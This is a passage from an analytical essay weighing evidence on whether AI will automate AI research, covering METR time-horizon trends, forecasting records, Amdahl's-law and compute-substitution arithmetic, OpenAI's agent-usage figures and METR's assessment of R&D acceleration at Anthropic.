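By early 2026 the leading models were becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but these were soon too few. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the estimate of the task length at which it would succeed half the time depends on a few results or on extrapolation beyond the data. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16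 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published measurements on new and harder tasks. They found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

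If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, the leading horizon in November 2026 would have been about eight hours. Progress has clearly been faster, but it is hard to tell exactly how much faster from individual measurements. The rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's estimate of 3.6 months. However, the February measurement was so uncertain that the same comparison is consistent with a doubling time of under four months, or with no growth at all, and METR changed the tasks between the two measurements. METR's estimate is more reliable than any comparison of two measurements because it comes from a trend over many models.

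The update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

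The failure at designing evaluations is directly relevant to AI R&D. Wen and colleagues expected the design of good evaluations to become the main bottleneck in safety research. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving at hard-to-score tasks. For the third premise, the rate of improvement matters more than the present level, since a model that is poor at judgment today could be good at it in two years. Estimating that rate, however, requires measurements of several generations of models, and METR has far fewer for judgment than for programming.

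### From 27 hours to a work year

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time needed to reach a longer task is

months = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ 27 hours)

A work month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times the present horizon, or 2.6 doublings. A work year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the present horizon, or 6.2 doublings. The table also shows the 80 per cent standard, assuming it still trails by two doublings.

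| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work month, half the time | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work year, half the time | 22 months | 43 months |
| Work month, 80% of the time | 17 months | 32 months |
| Work year, 80% of the time | 30 months | 57 months |

Counting from November 2026, models would complete month-long tasks half the time by September 2027 at the faster pace and by June 2028 at the slower one. They would do the same for year-long tasks by October 2028 or July 2030, respectively. When Kwa and colleagues extended their trend in March 2025, they expected models to reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031.

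An error in the starting point makes little difference. If the true horizon today were 2.7 hours instead of 27, every date projected at the faster pace would be one year later. An error in the doubling time is more serious because it accumulates with each doubling. A doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 delays the projected date for the year-long task by 21 months.

Direct measurement is unlikely to settle the matter in advance. If METR timed two people on each of 50 month-long tasks, the work would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one person. Fifty year-long tasks would take a hundred person-years, and many of the attempts would fail. Anyone who says a model has a one-year horizon will therefore probably be relying on extrapolation or on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken.

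### From a year-long task to a researcher

Suppose the faster projection is right, and in late 2028 a model completes half of all year-long tasks of the kind METR uses. Concluding that the model can replace a researcher would still require several more assumptions.

How much work a year-long task contains depends on who is doing it. METR times people who are new to the project, such as a contractor or a recent hire, because an agent also starts without background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software on five real repairs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio held for longer work, a newcomer's working year of 2,000 hours would correspond to between 110 and 400 hours for someone who knows the project, or about three to ten weeks. Five repairs is a small sample, and a newcomer's disadvantage probably shrinks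 during a year on one project. Even so, an experienced researcher gets much more done in a year than a contractor who is new to the project.

The tasks are also tidier than research. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many each of their longer tasks had. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered models' success by roughly 8 per cent, compared with what the length of the task would predict. If this relationship continued in a straight line, models would succeed about half as often on a task with 9 features as on an average METR task of the same length, and almost never on a task with 15. Nobody knows whether the relationship does continue,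 because the test had no tasks that messy.

A defender of the trend can reply that messy tasks may simply be automated later than tidy ones. When Kwa and colleagues divided their tasks into a tidier and a messier group, models improved about equally fast on both. On tasks of less than an hour, the success rate rose by about 40 percentage points in each group. This is the best available reason to think that improvement on tidy tasks extends to harder conditions. However, the two groups differed only slightly in messiness, and programs scored the results. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

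It is also unclear whether a year-long task is harder than many shorter ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Cotra doubts that many tasks are truly a year long. An hour of debugging is hard to divide, since each step depends on the last. A month-long software project divides fairly well, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces that different people can do. She suggests that a mathematician's year of work on one conjecture before a breakthrough may be an exception.

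If nearly all long projects can be split into shorter tasks, the extrapolation to 2,000 hours is too cautious. In the extreme case Cotra describes, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. The 50 per cent horizon would reach 80 hours within six months at the faster pace, though reliable performance would take longer. Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. In open-ended research, the division also changes as results come in, but the agents in the shadow evaluations kept dividing up work on a failing idea.

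The least supported assumption is that someone will supply the question and recognise the answer. Each METR task comes with instructions and a scoring program, but researchers often start a year's work with neither. Without a scoring program, a person would have to read a year's worth of machine research to find out which half was sound. A longer time horizon would help a researcher with the work between choosing the question and judging the answer, but it might not make either of those easier.

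### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

METR has long conceded that its tasks differ from most jobs. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work. In its defence, METR says that horizons also grew exponentially in the other domains it examined, though from different levels. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months both in software and in a field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter, that field would reach any given horizon about two years after software.

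In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the difference is larger and growing. He estimated benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared them with data OpenAI and Google had released about their internal research tasks. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

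A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it would delay the projections by 18 months at the faster pace. That delay is important but would hardly invalidate them. Naam's second finding is more damaging. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, real work follows a slower trend than the benchmarks, and adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast.

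Four months is too short to establish a trend, and the two kinds of horizon may differ for reasons unrelated to ability. Companies may define the length of a task differently from METR, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon. Still, the comparison uses the kind of work the third premise is about. METR found equal progress on messier tasks, but only in its own test set and with models released before mid-2025, so Naam's data deserve at least as much weight.

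### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

A chart can show that AI is improving at a steady or accelerating rate only if equal distances on its vertical axis represent equal gains. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such axis exists for AI capability. One extra degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one extra point on a benchmark may reflect a trivial or an enormous improvement. A model that scores higher on a test is probably better at the underlying skill, but the scores don't show how much better, so they can't establish whether progress in ability is exponential or slowing down.

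Time horizons can have this problem too, even though they are measured in fixed units of time. The step from one hour to two may require a very different improvement in a model from the step from 27 hours to 54. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

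GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had time horizons of 5 to 30 minutes, so some of the growth in horizons around the time of their release probably took less improvement than the chart suggests. Fithian found that difficulty rose almost evenly with task length outside that range, which supports METR's method for more recent models, up to the length of the longest tasks tested. Between a day and a year, there could be another range where difficulty rises slowly, or one where it rises sharply and research judgment becomes essential.

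METR defends its use of an exponential curve on the grounds that it fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. This answers critics who think the curve has the wrong shape, but Lewis questions what the axis measures. His argument doesn't affect the arithmetic above as a forecast of when models will complete month-long software tasks. It does undermine the inference that a model with ten times the horizon is ten times as capable, or that research judgment is a known number of doublings away.

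### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Another reason for doubt is that the recent acceleration may not extend to abilities whose results are harder to check, as Epoch AI warns. It found faster progress on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checkable answers suit reinforcement learning. WeirdML, a test in which models have no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI cautions that it had too little data from earlier models to detect one reliably.

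The faster trend may also end when companies can no longer increase reinforcement learning so quickly. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small share without enlarging its whole budget, but not for long. The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months was still equivalent to tenfold growth a year, but the prediction ran through 2027.

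The critics and METR agree more than their headlines suggest. METR added judgment tasks to its test because programming tasks alone could not show how far the gains extend. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor, who worked on the shadow evaluations, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the models' weak results. The two sides still disagree about whether the models' judgment will catch up with their programming.

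### How recent forecasts fared

Herbert Simon's predictions in the 1950s and 1960s were far too optimistic, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with about 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months to come true would have done quite well.

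The largest errors were in mathematics and programming. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. Models had already reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025, and they reached 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, which was above the average forecast. The best score was already 53 per cent at the end of 2025. Most panellists also expected METR's 80 per cent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached it in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours looked about right.

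In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved one of them. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

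Todd attributes his errors partly to doubt about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also thinks he misjudged low scores, because a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Correcting for this improved his forecasts, but the correction assumes a particular scale of progress, and Lewis argues that nobody can know which scale is right.

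One group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 in which the median for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It was somewhat low on simple computer use (60 per cent against an actual 72.6) and clearly low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62 per cent against 82). Forecasters can therefore be accurate about next year's scores. Todd's comparison shows errors in a consistent direction, but he chose which forecasts to examine.

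Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for earlier mistakes. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the highest 50 per cent time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

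The 27 hours METR reported in November is closer to her first forecast than to her revised one. The comparison is inexact because she was predicting results on tasks like METR's old ones, and the new ones are harder. She also correctly predicted that METR would struggle to make tasks long enough to measure the leading models. But her revision relied heavily on one measurement whose confidence interval spanned a factor of twelve. Having predicted progress that was too slow before is a reason to change a forecast, but it gives little guidance on how much to change it.

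### The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project predicts the automation of research itself, so its forecasts are more relevant to the third premise than any benchmark score, but also harder to test. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

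On 10 November 2026 the group changed its forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which uses a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

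The largest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The group inferred from it that AI was making progress at the company about 1.7 times as fast. Under even the most aggressive version of the group's earlier model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

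| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI automates its R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

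The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are far from independent. Several rely on evidence about one company over a short period, and all extend recent growth in some form. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR's assessment is too high, several of the dates would shift together. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the staff estimates may be too optimistic. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

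The model's treatment of research taste is its weakest part. In a typical run that matches the estimated speed-up, AI systems already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This estimate comes from how fast progress seems to be, since a large speed-up is easier to explain if AI has good taste. More direct tests suggest a lower level. Both papers in the shadow evaluations failed because of poor judgment, and most models on *TASTE* did no better than guessing. Those tests are small and used somewhat older models, and companies may have stronger systems that outsiders cannot test. But a large speed-up could also come from agents that do engineering extremely well under human direction, in which case a continued trend in speed would not lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

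### What the underestimates imply

The forecasts that Todd examined suggest that benchmark scores and automation need not move together, so the boldest forecasts of automation may be wrong even if AI beats forecasts of benchmark scores year after year. He and most other forecasters were badly wrong about mathematics, but they correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. Someone who knew every benchmark score in advance could still have overestimated how much work AI would take over.

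*AI 2027* is the clearest example. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts and cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. Naam calculates that the horizons it implies are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success and 114 times as long as Google's. The scenario can be nearly right about the pace of revenue and general progress and still greatly overstate the length of the tasks that a real company can trust AI to do. Likewise, none of the models that Hong tested on real work met Epoch AI's standard, although two of them top the Epoch Capabilities Index.

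The underestimates count against people who dismissed rapid progress as hype. They also weaken any argument that full automation must be distant because some ability is decades away, since AI researchers said solving famous mathematical problems was decades away less than two years before AI solved one. How much they should change a forecast of full automation depends on how the forecast was made. Someone who expected automation a fixed number of years after models mastered FrontierMath should bring the date forward by about three years, because the scores arrived that much earlier than Todd had expected. A forecaster who expected research judgment to be the last obstacle learns much less from FrontierMath, because its questions and answers already exist, and would repeat the first-step fallacy by inferring more from the scores.

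METR could build a comparable record for judgment by giving its evaluation-design task to each new generation of models and having researchers score the results without knowing which model wrote them. At the present pace, the time horizon would grow tenfold in one year of such tests. If the designs were still useless after that, it would be hard to argue that judgment improves along with the length of task a model can complete. If researchers began using the designs in their own work, forecasters would have their first direct evidence of how far judgment lags behind programming.

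## From automated tasks to faster AI research

Premise 4 of the argument for full automation holds that automating the tasks of research automates and speeds up research as a whole. This could be false even if AI took over one task after another on schedule, because a system that could do most research tasks might still speed up research only a little. Testing the premise takes some arithmetic and some knowledge of what happens inside AI companies. Since September 2026, the public has had much more evidence about two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

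### How the slow parts limit the whole

Suppose that a project takes one unit of time, and that AI makes a share p of the work s times faster. That share now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole project takes (1 − p) + p/s, and

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, the work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, a project that took 1 unit of time now takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 units, which is about 3.6 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the other 20 per cent of the work still takes 0.2 units, so the project can never go more than 5 times faster. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project for other values.

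| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 80 per cent row, making the AI another ten times faster raises the speed-up by only a third. Extending the AI to 95 per cent of the work at its original speed nearly doubles the speed-up. So once agents write code quickly, a demonstration that they can write it even faster is weak evidence that research will speed up much. It matters much more whether they can take on new tasks, such as choosing experiments.

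Amdahl's law treats research as a fixed list of tasks, but people change what they do when part of their work takes much less time. A researcher who can get an experiment coded in ten minutes may run twenty rough experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. If the extra experiments are useful, research gains more than the law predicts.

### When research also needs computing power

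AI research uses computing power as well as labour. Someone with an idea for a better training method has to test it on chips, and a company cannot get ten times as many chips because its staff have become ten times as productive. Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula that, for equal weights, is

Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here Y is research output, L is labour and C is computing power, each measured against a starting level of 1. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

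When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/C). Ten times the labour with the same computing power gives 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8 times the output, and no amount of labour can more than double it. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, and adding labour can raise output without limit.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
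|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

A thousandfold increase in labour is plausible, because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. The value of σ therefore determines whether the gain is modest or explosive. Chan and colleagues write that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could limit acceleration, although they think at least some speed-up is plausible.

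### Why the ceilings can rise

People who expect rapid progress reply that p can grow. If AI goes from doing 80 per cent of the work to 95 per cent, the ceiling on the speedup rises from 5 times to 20, and at 99 per cent it is 100 times. Faster research may also produce systems that can do the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is right, but the reply depends on AI becoming able to do those tasks, which is premise 3. Someone who expects research judgment to stay with people for years cannot answer the objection about the ceiling by saying that p will grow.

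AI can also reduce the computing power that research needs. An agent can find a bug before it ruins a large run, stop a failing run early, or make the training program faster, as agents have done in propose-and-score loops. If these savings let each chip support twice as much research, C doubles. With σ at 0.5, ten times the labour then gives 2 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 3.3 times the output instead of 1.8. Some of the savings may be illusory, however. Testing ideas on small models takes less compute, but a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, as happened at Anthropic with one of the best methods from the weak-to-strong agents.

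Companies also keep buying more chips. Kwa (2026) writes that computing power for AI is tripling every year, which, on one estimate of its importance, multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year. This growth keeps progress going when labour is short, but it does not by itself explain an acceleration, since companies were buying more chips before AI agents did any research.

### What eight times as much code implies

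Anthropic has reported that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024, but says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa tried to work out what the figure implies in a note. He presents its conclusions as his own because others at METR disagree with them.

He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding and other work had to go together in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code, because researchers could only have doubled their other work by spending all their time on it. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that no such strict bottleneck exists, or that much of the new code is worth little.

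If each line is worth as much as before, and researchers divide their time sensibly, a Cobb-Douglas function implies that output per researcher rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. This estimate hardly changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and to about 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, as an earlier METR experiment suggested it might. Kwa settles on about 2.5, counting only AI's help with code.

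The assumption that people use their time sensibly may not hold. Kwa mentions that METR staff now build web interfaces and diagrams they would never have made by hand. Researchers may also write more code because coding has become more enjoyable.

Even a true gain of 2.5 would not make the company's AI progress 2.5 times faster, because computing power also limits progress. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55. By that rule, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace. This could explain why Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the pace of its progress, although its staff were producing several times as much code.

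### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two targets. By September 2026 the company was to have an AI assistant that could work at the level of a research intern, and by March 2028 a more capable AI researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met the first target. It defines a research intern as an AI system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the tasks and supervise the work, so the milestone does not cover whole research projects.

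OpenAI's figures show that its staff adopted agents quickly. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for about 3.1 hours for every hour that a person worked. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and those in the top tenth used more than $7,000. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025.

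The company also sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All six grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a very small part of the total.

Agents became more successful at tasks of most lengths, but they still needed help. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These interventions limit s, the speedup of the automated part of the work in Amdahl's law. If a six-hour task takes half an hour of a person's attention, AI has made that task at most 12 times faster for the researcher, however quickly the agent works. The success rates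 may also overstate the agents' abilities, because OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which are probably the easier ones to check.

Most of these numbers measure how much agents are used, which is an input to research. An agent that runs all night on a hopeless idea adds as much to the 3.1 agent-workdays as one that runs all night and finds a better training method, and ten agents that try the same fix in parallel count ten times. The figure could also understate the agents' work, since an agent often finishes in an hour what takes a person several. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* treats the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. The number of experiments is closer to a measure of progress, but OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period,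 and twice as many experiments don't necessarily produce twice as much knowledge.

OpenAI makes several of these points itself. It expects overall progress to lag behind its metrics because the hardest tasks to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. It still believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. A drop in requests for technical help supports this better than the amounts of computing do. Staff now post fewer questions in an internal technical help channel, and several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall. One of those teams has ended its sessions to spend the time on other improvements. Agents appear to have removed a real delay, though OpenAI does not estimate how much time this saves.

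The report also contains an accidental test of how scarce computing power is. In August OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allotted to those experiments fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Researchers offset about 85 per cent of that fall by using more chips for experiments on other models. They probably had these experiments waiting, since they found a use for so many chips within a week.

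### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

If companies ask their researchers how much faster they work with AI, the answers can be unreliable. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

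The first trial provides little evidence about current tools. In February 2026 METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now completed tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, and the newcomers in 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included no change, and METR considered the data unreliable, largely because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

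Some developers refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The trial lost the people and the tasks for which AI helped most, so the true time saving was probably larger than METR measured. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more participants.

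Self-reports from AI companies are much higher. In March 2026, the median respondent to Anthropic's survey reported a fourfold gain in output. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold speed-up of labour would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

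The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their speed by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. An error of that size could not by itself make no gain look like a fourfold one, so the trial does not justify dismissing reports of fourfold gains altogether. But people can also overstate their gains by counting work that was hardly worth doing. Someone who makes a chart in five minutes instead of two hours has worked 24 times faster, yet has gained almost nothing if nobody needed the chart. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a later survey of AI use.

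### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most informative study so far. It looked for acceleration in the models Anthropic produces and did not rely mainly on what Anthropic's staff believed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and figures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

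METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
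| Growth of the index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons with those companies misleading. The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 matters a lot, because 1.4 would be a noticeable improvement, while 1.9 would mean nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

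METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration at present, and stresses how uncertain this is. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Starting from the lower estimate of 1.4, the factor is about 1.3. Some news reports did not separate AI's share from the total, including Newsroom America, which wrote that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two".

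The index also covers only part of research, because its benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks. METR describes the link between scores and wider abilities as uncertain. A company can double its rate of improvement on such tasks without improving research judgment any faster. The comparison also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level, which Lewis disputes for all such scales. Finally, an acceleration factor depends on its reference period. If Anthropic made unusually slow progress before October 2025, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration.

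Readers cannot check the strongest evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up its competitors. The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

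The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the redactions that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one, noting that METR presents the index only as the part of its case it was free to describe. That is a reasonable inference about METR's confidence, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

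METR also disclosed some reasons for caution about the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. During the process, Anthropic also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

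Anthropic's estimates had come close to METR's. In August the company wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the confidential version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

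None of this is full automation. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

### How fast the researchers must be working

A company whose progress doubles because of AI must have sped up its researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the reasoning. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

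1. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because better algorithms make that power go further. If each used to supply half of the progress and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, output rises with the square root of labour. The labour must then speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
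3. Each improvement is harder to find than the one before. After months of faster progress, keeping up the pace takes a still larger speed-up. Cotra suggests about 10.

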